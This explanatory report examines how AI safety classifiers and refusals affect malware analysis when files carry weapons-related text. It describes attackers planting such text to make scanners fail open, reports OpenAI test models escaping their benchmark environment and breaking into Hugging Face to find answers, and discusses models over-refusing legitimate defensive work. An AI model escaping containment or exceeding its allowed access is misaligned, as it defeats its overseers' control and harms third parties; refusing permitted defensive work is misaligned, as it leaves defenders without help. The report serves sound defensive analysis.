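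The zero for computer security may not hold for malware analysis, because exam questions about security concepts are very different from live malicious code. Anthropic also tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks.

The test is also a snapshot. Its opening caveat is that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, and Anthropic did so in August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By September, Anthropic counted biology among the categories with the fewest false positives.

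Fable 5 still doesn't answer many biology requests that Anthropic considers dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes), including requests about virology, toxicology and drug design. A scanner that reads bioinformatics packages could easily find such material in ordinary code, and Anthropic hasn't published a false-positive rate for such code.

A request about nuclear weapons is less certain to trigger one of Fable 5's fallbacks, because the subjects Anthropic lists for them are mainly offensive cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and work on AI models. The GuardBreaker comment contains a request about a nuclear weapon, so it might pass the biology check and reach the main model.

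### The model's own judgement

If the input check lets the file through, the main model may still decline in its own words. Opus 4.6 wrote no such refusal in Guzmán Lorenzo's seven tests, but other models might.

When the model itself refuses, the scanner receives the refusal as a normal, completed answer with no refusal marker. According to Anthropic, only a classifier's block triggers a fallback, so the scanner doesn't automatically get a second opinion either.

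### The output check

The system also checks the answer while the model is writing it. With each new token, the 2025 output classifier updated a score estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score crossed the threshold, the system stopped the answer but couldn't take back text it had already sent.

That classifier checked only the answer. In the 2026 paper, Anthropic replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. The change made the safeguard harder to bypass, with testers finding about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

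A classifier that sees the whole exchange could help or hinder malware analysis. If the model writes a good report that mentions the weapons comment and explains that it's a decoy, the classifier has a better chance of recognising the report as an analysis. But it also sees the attacker's comment, which might raise the score. The published tests don't cover this situation.

A block at this stage may leave the scanner with only part of a report. If the report first describes the package's genuine machine-learning functions and stops before it reaches the payload, a program that reads only this text could easily conclude that the package is safe. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output that comes before a refusal.

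### What the scanner receives

Web servers use numbered codes to report the result of a request. A code of 200 means success, while codes in the 400s and 500s mean errors. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the scanner still receives a 200, and a field called the stop reason marks the refusal.

A company that watches its systems for errors will therefore not notice these refusals, as Anthropic's developer guide warns. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, is a natural choice for large scanning jobs, but its results are more misleading. The system labels a refused item "succeeded" and shows the refusal only in the stop reason.

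In Anthropic's apps, the fallback model is currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Fallback doesn't cover every refusal, even if a scanner's developer has turned it on. If the second model is overloaded, the scanner gets the original refusal back, so fallback can fail just when a wave of malicious packages is producing many refusals. Fallback isn't available for batches, and a scanner that passes parts of a job to other models has to set it up separately for each. The second model can also refuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes blocks on Opus 5 itself, including for biology.

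The same block can look different depending on the software between the model and the developer. In the June test, Claude Code reported it as a hard error, which the tester warned could halt a larger job. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a final refusal as "content_filter", so a developer who checks only for the word "refusal" would miss it.

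OpenAI uses a mixture of delays, errors and bans. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra automated check can delay a response, which the product may then not show. The company suggests that users whose harmless requests are blocked try again with a narrower request and less detail. A scanner can't do this, because the attacker controls what the file contains. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a named error that can appear partway through an answer, and says the checks may sometimes flag legitimate defensive work.

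Repeated blocks can have worse consequences. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to the model. Customers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole company. This suits a chat app better than a malware scanner, because the risky text a scanner submits comes from strangers' files. In principle, attackers who planted enough weapons text could make a security company look like a dangerous customer. OpenAI's documentation doesn't discuss that case.

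Google reports a block differently depending on the service. Google's *Safety settings* says that a block in the Gemini API produces a 400 error and a code giving the reason, which is hard to overlook. On Google Cloud, which also offers Gemini, a blocked answer comes back with its content removed. In the example program in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the answer's text is then "None", Python's value for nothing, and a separate field gives the reason.

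Google's adjustable filters are off by default in recent models. They cover subjects such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content, but have no separate category for CBRN weapons. Whether planted weapons text triggers a refusal may therefore depend more on Gemini's training than on these filters, although Google also has built-in protections that customers can't adjust, and it doesn't list them all. Microsoft's Azure service, which rents out OpenAI's models, returns an error naming the category that caused the block, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*.

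### When no answer counts as no finding

A program can easily treat a missing answer as a clean result without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer writes a scanner that sends an alert if the model's answer contains the word "malicious". An empty answer or a polite refusal doesn't contain the word, so the scanner lets the file through without an alert, just as it would a harmless file. Engineers call this failing open, which means that the system lets a file through when the check on it didn't finish.

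A scanner like Desimone's, which sends an alert when the verdict is malicious, is safe only if its developer has also decided what should happen when there is no verdict. Developers of two-stage systems like Datadog's need to make the same decision for the first stage.

The alternative is to fail closed, which means holding the file until another check clears it. OpenAI recommends this for AI agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, so that an action doesn't go ahead if its review is unavailable. The same principle works for malware, where a refused file could go to another model, pattern-matching rules, a sealed-off test machine or a person. ESET advises businesses to find out what their AI tools inspect, where the tools are used in the decision process, and what happens when one refuses.

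Failing open is sometimes reasonable, though. If the safeguard blocks many harmless files, a scanner that fails closed will hold up a lot of legitimate software. Developers whose releases are repeatedly delayed will push to loosen or remove the check. The disruption from failing closed depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

### An illustrative day of scanning

An invented example shows how much the rate matters. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files a day and 20 are malicious. Ten of those 20 contain planted text, which stops the model 35% of the time, or on 3.5 files a day on average. Assume also that the model catches every malicious file it finishes reading, and that a person who reviews a refused file always judges it correctly.

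| What the scanner does with a refusal | Malicious files missed per day | Harmless files sent to a person | Malicious share of the files reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the file through | 3.5 | 0 | No review |
| Sends it to a person, with a 0.5% false-positive rate | 0 | about 50 | 1 in 15 |
| Sends it to a person, with a 5% false-positive rate | 0 | about 500 | 1 in 144 |

At ten minutes a file, the lower false-positive rate means about nine hours of review a day, which one or two people could manage. The higher rate means about 84 hours, or more than ten people working full time, and they would spend nearly all of that time on harmless files. Reviewers with that workload tend to start clearing files without checking them properly. At the 0.05% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured on its general traffic, reviewers would see only about five harmless files a day, and roughly two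 in five of the files they reviewed would be malicious.

The 35% comes from the Talos test, which counted refusals along with any other outcome that suited the attacker. The true figure for weapons text could be close to zero if the model detects the trick, as Opus 4.6 seemed to, or close to 100% if a classifier blocks text because of its subject alone. In the second case, a scanner that fails open would miss all ten files. The 0.5% and 5% are also assumptions, since no lab has published a false-positive rate for malware scanning. A team that used Fable 5 in June to scan only biology software might have seen refusals on most of its files.

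The example also leaves out refusals caused by the malicious code itself, which would affect files with no planted text. And it assumes that attackers don't adapt. If they learned that a scanner failed open, they could put the text in all 20 malicious files, and the number missed would double to seven. With human review at the lower rate, the same change would add only three or four files to the roughly 53 sent to reviewers. Attackers could respond by overwhelming the reviewers with harmless files that contain weapons text. ESET describes a similar tactic, in which attackers steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval and take advantage of the delay.

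## The case for letting models analyse these files

The main argument for letting models read malware that mentions weapons is that the attacker decides what the file contains. If some text makes models refuse, an attacker can easily add it, and the defender still has to examine the file. The attacker's own tools aren't bound by any lab's usage policy. A lab that blocks every such file therefore hinders defenders while barely affecting attackers.

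Somebody added weapons text in both the Hades and GuardBreaker cases, which supports the first half of this argument. The evidence that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers comes mostly from a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and a study of students defending computer networks. Both concern cybersecurity safeguards, so they only partly support the argument about CBRN safeguards.

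### When planted text is worth adding

Adding the text helps an attacker if it raises the chance that the file gets past the scanner, even if it doesn't always cause a refusal. Whether it does depends on how often the text causes a refusal, what the scanner does with refused files, and whether the text makes the model more suspicious when it does read the file.

chance of getting through = (refusal rate × share of refused files let through) + (1 − refusal rate) × miss rate when the model reads the file

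In Cloudflare's test, models missed about 33% of malicious scripts with no text added. Suppose that weapons text makes malicious scripts easier to spot, and that models miss only 20% (an invented figure) of those they don't refuse to analyse. If the scanner lets every refused file through, the text helps the attacker if it causes refusals more than about 16% of the time. If the scanner lets half of them through, that threshold rises to about 43%. If it holds every refused file until another check catches it, the text always hurts the attacker.

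Attackers have a reason to plant weapons text only if the lab's model refuses fairly often and the scanner's developer handles refusals badly. Either company could remove most of that incentive, though a scanner that blocks files whenever the model refuses can create a lot of human review.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The AI uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

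The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to work out their order, find which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the log to leading commercial models. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

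The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face said the work took hours with AI instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face said its own work was blocked while "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", and called this "the asymmetry problem". It didn't name the providers that had blocked it, and it added that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

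Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" or have your account flagged. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that his business is built around open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them before. She also quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble.

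Hugging Face published the fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), that account identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The wording suggests that they did some of it. Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 on 1 July with the stricter cybersecurity classifier described earlier, so the team's requests to Fable probably went through it. Fable's fallback for cybersecurity requests is also an Opus model, which would have been little help if Opus was refusing to analyse the same logs.

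Forlini's article includes no response from Anthropic. OpenAI did respond, but because its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, when they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives verified defenders looser safeguards, and encouraged other defenders to apply.

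### How far the Hugging Face case goes

The case is good evidence that safeguards can block urgent, legitimate security work. The team had real attack data and an obvious reason to study it, but couldn't reword the data to make it look less alarming. Malware scanners have the same problem, since they analyse files that other people wrote.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about attackers. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it didn't know whether the intruder was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It turned out to be neither. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' cybersecurity refusals for the test and run them without the classifiers it uses on its public products. A criminal couldn't have rented those models in that state, so we can't infer from the incident how much the safeguards on public models hold back ordinary attackers.

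There is other evidence that attackers use AI. Forlini reports that earlier that month the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world. Attackers can also download GLM 5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Whether attackers use AI hardly matters for planted weapons text, because they can paste a comment into a file without it.

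The refusals also didn't cause a missed detection. Hugging Face had already spotted the intrusion, using a system in which a language model sorts through security alerts. The refusals came later, while the team was investigating. Unlike some automated scanners, the investigators could see the refusals and try something else. The refusals delayed the team and made it spend effort on switching, but the company hasn't said how many hours it lost.

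The harm was not very widespread either. According to an account in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the benchmark. A faster investigation might have spared the company some disruption, but nobody has shown that it would have changed this outcome.

### Refusals in a student defence competition

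In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues, of the AI data company Scale AI, tried to measure how often models refuse to help cyber defenders. They collected 2,390 single requests that students made during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore came from someone with permission to do security work.

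The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All three date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. The researchers used a program to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals.

| Requests | Counted as refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
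| With a word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| About making systems more secure (hardening) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with attack-related words as requests without them. The researchers didn't compare matched pairs, though they describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. People who write "exploit" or "payload" may well be asking for something different from people who don't. In one example from the paper, a student in a competition asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The request was legitimate in the competition, but a model had no way to determine that.

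The researchers also tested whether specific words caused the refusals. They trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack-related words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One given a numerical summary of the request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The refusals apparently depended mostly on how closely the whole request resembled harmful ones, and only a little on individual words.

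This matters for planted text because a long comment about weapons could change what the whole request resembles, even if the analyst's question is ordinary. The study didn't test that, and Guzmán Lorenzo's seven tests suggest that a newer model can sometimes distinguish the comment from the question.

### Why stating authorisation may not help

Surprisingly, models refused requests more often when students said they were authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a claim may draw attention to the request's sensitivity, or may resemble a jailbreak, since people who want a model to misbehave often claim to be security researchers.

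Ignoring unsupported claims of authority is sensible, because anyone can type one. The attackers behind Hades put a false claim about the model's restrictions in their comment. But a model that becomes more suspicious when given a true claim creates a problem for security companies, which naturally tell it that its job is to analyse malware.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The published percentages imply that only somewhat more than a hundred of the 2,390 requests contained a statement of authorisation. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that had both such a statement and an attack-related word, and the percentages imply that there were about ten of these. Students may also have been more likely to mention the competition when asking for something that sounded bad.

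The researchers tried to deal with this by having a model rewrite the refused requests without the claim of authorisation. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, asking a model again sometimes gets an answer even if the wording hasn't changed, and the paper doesn't report results for resending the original requests. The effect of removing the claim is therefore probably smaller than the drop.

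### How accurate the refusal counts are

The program that counted refusals overcounted them. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and decided by majority which were refusals. They labelled 35% as refusals, the program labelled 50%, and their labels matched on 80% of the answers. So the program wrongly counted about 35 of the 200 answers as refusals and missed about five.

The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may be especially inflated. The program counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, but an analyst may want to be told that a file is potentially malicious. Even if the program was as accurate on malware as on the 200 checked answers, the true rate would be about 26%, which is still high for a team that depends on the answers.

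The count could also miss refusals. The program looked for phrases in the answer, so it couldn't have recognised a block that returned no text, which Fable 5's classifiers can produce. The study's rates for 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to current systems, which could refuse more or less often.

The paper by Campbell and colleagues also doesn't show that refusals made anyone less secure. They say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper doesn't report the result. Their concern about automated defenders is also an argument rather than a finding. They point out that a student can reword a question or look up the answer, while an automated agent may fail silently and report that it has finished. That worry is reasonable, given how some scanners handle refusals.

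### From cybersecurity to weapons safeguards

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the student study involves weapons text, but some of their findings apply to CBRN safeguards because the cause of the refusals is general. If a safeguard screens requests by subject and can't verify the sender, a defender's request will look much like an attacker's. Defenders also can't remove the material that triggers refusals, because it's part of what they have to examine.

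The comparison between defenders and attackers is less relevant to CBRN safeguards than to cybersecurity safeguards. Cybersecurity safeguards are meant to stop hackers, so if hackers can get equally good help elsewhere, the safeguards achieve little and mostly hinder defenders. CBRN safeguards are meant to stop people who want to make weapons, and a malware author who plants a comment about a bomb usually isn't one of them. Even if malware authors can use other tools, the safeguards may still be stopping other people from making weapons.

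For the same reason, Sacks's argument doesn't settle the CBRN question. It applies to CBRN safeguards only if freely available models give as much help with weapons as the restricted ones would. The incident provides no evidence on that, because Hugging Face found only that GLM 5.2 would help analyse an intrusion.

Defenders also need less from the model when the text is planted. Hugging Face's team was investigating attack commands and needed the model to explain them. Somebody analysing the Hades script only needs to know what the code below the comment does, and a lab could allow that without letting the model answer any questions about weapons.

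Even some strong critics of AI safeguards accept some limits. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng (2026) used the Hugging Face incident to argue for open-weight models and accused AI companies of stoking fear to win favourable regulation. Yet he also wrote that models should refuse some requests, including those for detailed directions to harm other people. That description clearly covers instructions for making a weapon, but not a report that a file steals passwords, whatever the file's comments mention.

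The asymmetry argument is a good reason not to refuse a whole file because it mentions weapons. It doesn't justify removing CBRN safeguards, and it barely applies to embedded CBRN content, where the sensitive material may be real. Opus and Fable also refused much of Hugging Face's work because of attack commands alone, so changing the CBRN safeguards might not be enough to get malware analysed.

### Can defenders simply use something else?

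A lab could accept all of this and still keep the block, arguing that defenders have other ways to examine a file. They can use pattern-matching rules and isolated test machines, and Hugging Face found an open-weight model that did what commercial models refused to do. A refusal does little harm if defenders can easily switch to another tool.

Older methods may often be enough for planted text in a single file. They are less useful when a team needs an explanation of thousands of events, as Hugging Face did, and an open-weight model is then the more realistic alternative.

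Such a model can be expensive to run. Forkast describes GLM 5.2 as having 744 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and a licence that lets anyone use it. The model alone takes up about 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or about 372 if compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is far more than an ordinary office computer has. Hugging Face already ran AI infrastructure and had staff who knew how to use it. A hospital or a small software company would probably have to buy or rent machines, learn to run the model and keep it secure, or pay a security firm to do so.

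The loss of capability seems to have been modest in July. Forlini cites a report that GLM 5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But Z.ai had released it only in mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face needed it. A company attacked in the spring would have had to use an older model. Open-weight models can also refuse. In the student study, the program counted refusals by Llama in 6.6% of cases. Hugging Face's success with attack commands doesn't show that GLM 5.2 would keep analysing a file after reaching a comment about biological weapons.

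Defenders could also lose access to the model. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) writes that if the United States had banned Chinese models because of the security risks they can carry, Hugging Face would have been left with the American models that had refused to help. Sherman takes those risks seriously, including possible hidden back doors, but thinks policymakers should first test how useful each country's models are to working defenders.

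Delay is the most serious problem in an emergency, because the intruder keeps working while a company waits for a lab to loosen its safeguards. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). He advises heads of security to test an open-weight model before they need one, because "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". OpenAI's offer of trusted access reached Hugging Face after the team had begun its investigation with GLM 5.2.

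Preparation removes much of this delay, as both Lee and Hugging Face say. A security company that routinely scans packages can set up a second model in advance and send refused files to it automatically. The block would then cost it some money and perhaps make its scans less accurate. Organisations that haven't prepared would lose the most, and these are likely to be smaller ones with no security team to notice a refusal.

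## What an analysis could reveal, and the case for restriction

Whoever submits a file for analysis already has its contents, so one can argue that the model's report leaks nothing. This argument is nearly decisive for planted weapons text like the Hades and GuardBreaker comments, which contain no actual weapons information.

The reply is much weaker for embedded CBRN content, because a person can hold an encrypted document for years without reading any of it. A better measure of a leak is how much a reader learns from the model's output that they couldn't have learned from the file unaided. This depends on the reader's skill. A specialist who could decode a document in an afternoon learns almost nothing extra from a model that decodes it in a minute, but a less skilled person may learn everything in it.

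### From a verdict to an explanation

Suppose a firm finds a program that steals passwords and also carries an encrypted technical document about a chemical weapon. How much a model's analysis of this program reveals depends mostly on how much the model prints.

An analysis could reveal as little as a verdict of "malicious" or "benign". That verdict holds at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, and it describes only the program, so the reader learns nothing about the weapon.

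A list of behaviours and network indicators is more useful. Network indicators are the addresses a program contacts, which a firm can block and look for in its records. The firm can also use the list to work out which passwords to change and which machines to check, and for most malware that is the main purpose of the analysis. None of this information comes from the document. Malware that sabotages machinery needs a little more care because its behaviour includes physical effects. A firm that knows the program changes an industrial controller's settings knows enough to disconnect the controller. Describing the settings and their effects on the plant goes beyond a list of behaviours.

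The model could also label the embedded content, for example as "an encrypted technical document, apparently about chemical weapons". The reader learns that the material exists but can't make anything from the label alone. A firm that sees the label can stop passing the file around and find somebody qualified to handle it. But someone sorting through stolen files might use such labels to decide which ones to decrypt, so a vague label is safer than a precise one.

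A model that deobfuscates malware may reveal the whole document hidden in it. If the document is in a standard encoding that free tools reverse in seconds, the model adds little. If it is under several layers of encryption, like the payloads in the poisoned ensmallen package, few people would have reached it on their own. Firms have a legitimate need for the deobfuscated code but rarely need to see the document, though a model may have to decode a whole block of data to find out which parts are code.

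An explanation or correction can reveal more than the file contains. A weapons document may be incomplete, wrong in places or too technical for the person holding it. A model that fills the gaps, fixes the mistakes and explains the result adds knowledge, which is a reason to restrict analysis even when the submitter already has the file.

Some critics doubt that models have much to add. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a classifier guarding nuclear secrets is moot if Claude never had access to them. She was responding to a classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which separated concerning from harmless nuclear conversations with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Her argument is good when somebody just asks the model a question, but weaker when a file contains real secrets.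 The file then supplies what the training data lacked, and the model may need only general physics and engineering to make sense of it.

### Readers who never had the file

An analysis often reaches people other than the person who submitted the file. Desimone's scanner posts its alerts to a chat channel. Security firms write reports for customers and publish some of them, and automated systems may store the model's answers in logs that many employees can open. These readers never had the file, so even a passage the submitter could easily have read is new to them.

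The lab that runs the model also receives the file. AGID (2026), the Italian government's digital agency, used OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-5.4 to investigate malware that arrived in several stages. The model reconstructed the whole chain by itself and identified the type of malware. AGID was impressed, but it questioned whether it could rely only on cloud models, partly because of cost and partly because of confidentiality limits on sensitive samples. It also noted that every stage of such a chain produces new files and data. If the malware contained CBRN information, investigators would have to keep each of these from people who shouldn't see it.

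Checking who submitted a file doesn't stop these other readers from seeing the sensitive material. Leaving it out of the output keeps it from all of them except the lab.

### Stuxnet

Some malware does contain CBRN information, if the term is used broadly enough to include information about nuclear and chemical plants. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) analyzed the malware for the security company Symantec and concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that its final goal was to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the plant's operators.

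Stuxnet's code set numbered addresses to particular values. Symantec admitted in its post about the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that nobody could tell from the code whether an address belonged to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. The company publicly asked for help from people who had programmed large industrial systems.

Analysts worked out the rest over several years. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear programmes, compared Symantec's findings with what it knew about Iran's centrifuges and thought that Stuxnet could plausibly disrupt them. In a later analysis, reposted on Seenthis, the institute found that the code contained what appeared to be an exact description of how the plant had arranged its centrifuges. Symantec confirmed the purpose of one disabled part of the attack only after obtaining an older version in which that part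 worked. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes the older version as an attack on the plant's valves, whereas later versions changed the speed of its centrifuges.

The analysts therefore learned how an enrichment plant was laid out and how someone could disrupt it. Neither amounts to instructions for building a weapon, although the layout of a working plant might interest somebody who wanted to build one. The analysts also needed knowledge from outside the file. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a detailed study of the attack, combines the code with intelligence on the plant's design and background on the enrichment process. A model that could supply that background would have given the file's holder far more information than the file did.

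### Triton

The Triton malware attacked petrochemical facilities in the Middle East in August 2017, according to McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems*. It targeted the safety system, which shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous. According to samvartaka (2018), an independent researcher, it was the first publicly known malware to target industrial safety controllers. The security company FireEye, in an analysis that Security Affairs quotes, judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was trying to develop a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident.

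Analysts who studied Triton learned mostly about the controllers. *TRITON* (2018), a paper from the Black Hat security conference, describes how researchers bought the parts of a safety system and assembled a working copy. They took apart the software that engineers use to manage the system and combined the results with an analysis of the malware to work out the controllers' proprietary protocol, or set of communication rules.

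That knowledge could help another attacker interfere with a plant full of hazardous chemicals, but it contains nothing about how to make a chemical weapon. The researchers also used the knowledge to build a defensive tool that shows engineers what their safety controllers are sending and receiving, and that can detect Triton on a network. If a model had withheld everything about the protocol, that would have included the information they needed to build the tool.

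### fast16

fast16 comes closest to weapons design. The security company SentinelOne made this malware public in April 2026, more than twenty years after its authors built it. It finds certain engineering programs and changes their calculations so that the results are slightly wrong. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) suggests a nuclear target but stops short of confirming one. Its researchers found that one of the likely targets was simulation software that public reports had linked to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons.

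Symantec's *Fast16* goes further and concludes that the malware tampered specifically with simulations of nuclear detonations, almost certainly to sabotage a weapons programme. David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told the journalist Kim Zetter that the evidence pointed to Iran, though he couldn't rule out other countries. Analysts worked out which simulations the malware looked for and under what conditions it falsified them. Whoever chose those conditions must have understood weapons physics, but the malware spoils a weapon designer's results and doesn't show anyone how to produce correct ones.

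The history of fast16 is also the best evidence that people can have a file without understanding it. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, somebody uploaded a sample to VirusTotal in October 2017. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found it in 2019 but for years couldn't work out what it was for. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, eventually made progress with the help of AI.

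SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, later used fast16 to test AI models. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of the results, reports that five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed when working alone. At best, they mistook fast16 for a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as assistants, a task that had taken Kamluk three weeks took eight to ten hours, and a less experienced analyst could do it. Under human supervision, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed a harder, eight-stage version in all three runs. The account mentions no refusals, but some may have gone unreported.

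These results support both sides. They show how much a model can contribute to an important defensive investigation, but also that it can reveal a file's meaning to people who couldn't have found it themselves, which is the main concern behind restriction.

Symantec published the conditions that trigger fast16, so a lab that forbade its model to discuss them would be withholding information that is already public. But Symantec consulted nuclear experts before publishing. A model that explains an unknown file on request answers before anyone has judged whether the answer is safe to release.

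The analyses of Stuxnet, Triton and fast16 describe sabotage, and none reports usable instructions for making a weapon. Malware that steals documents might pick up such instructions, but it would normally send them to its operator rather than store them in its own code. Analysts might be more likely to find them on a server that the attackers used. The case for restriction therefore depends less on real malware than on what people might submit as malware.

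### An exemption that anyone could claim

If a lab exempted malware analysis from its CBRN safeguards, someone who wanted help with a weapon could present the request as a suspicious sample. The lab usually couldn't tell from the text whether the person was an analyst, and a broader exemption would give people more reason to pretend to be one.

According to Anthropic, people already disguise biological research in this way. Its September 2026 threat report describes a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's systems blocked the request. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic connected the work to a military research institute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked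 AI use linked to biological weapons research*. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that users don't announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to build a biological weapon.

The report's five biology cases all involved research, and the published accounts don't mention malware. The cases are evidence that people with dangerous projects claim a respectable professional purpose, but not that anyone has used malware analysis this way. It might appeal to them because an analyst has a good reason to submit alarming material and can't be expected to know what it is.

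But the exemption would help such a person less than it first appears to. Somebody who hides his own question in a file learns nothing when the model uncovers it. He gains only if the model then answers the question, or explains or corrects the technical material he put there. Somebody who has obtained an encrypted document he can't read could gain more, because the decoding alone might give him what he wants.

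Disguised requests are therefore a strong reason to stop a model from decoding and explaining weapons material for anyone who mentions malware. But nobody can build a weapon from a verdict on whether a file is malicious or from a list of what the program does, so the risk of disguised requests is a very weak reason to block those outputs. A lab that refuses to analyze the file at all blocks them too.

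### Extreme harm and small probabilities

Supporters of restriction can accept that disguised requests would be rare and rarely succeed, because their main concern is the size of the harm. A biological weapon could kill an enormous number of people, and a lab can't take back information it has released. Most damage from malware is smaller and easier to repair. For example, companies can change stolen passwords and rebuild infected machines.

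An invented example shows how this reasoning works. Suppose that decoding and explaining weapons material in malware would save defenders $50 million a year, and that a successful biological attack would cost $1 trillion. Allowing it would be a bad bargain if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by more than

$50 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 20,000.

Nobody can measure a probability that small. A cautious lab may reasonably start with a strict rule, because it can relax the rule later but can't recover information it has released. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5's biology classifier.

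But the same calculation can justify restricting almost anything. If the imagined catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny chance that a school biology answer contributes to it seems to outweigh the benefit to students. Fable 5's first classifier did block school biology, and Anthropic evidently didn't think that restriction was worth keeping. The harm to defenders isn't always small or reversible either, since Triton attacked a safety system meant to protect people's lives. So the argument for restriction needs some evidence that a model's help would make a real difference to someone trying to build a weapon.

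### How much help models give

The strongest claim comes from Anthropic, which said in August 2026, based on its own tests, that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. It concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. OpenAI has also treated its leading models as "High" in biological capability, a level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards.

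Outsiders can't easily check either judgement. A lab might exaggerate the danger to make its product sound impressive, but Anthropic annoyed legitimate customers by blocking most biology on Fable 5, which suggests that it took the risk seriously. The claim is also about biology, and is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because a group would still need materials and facilities that no model can supply.

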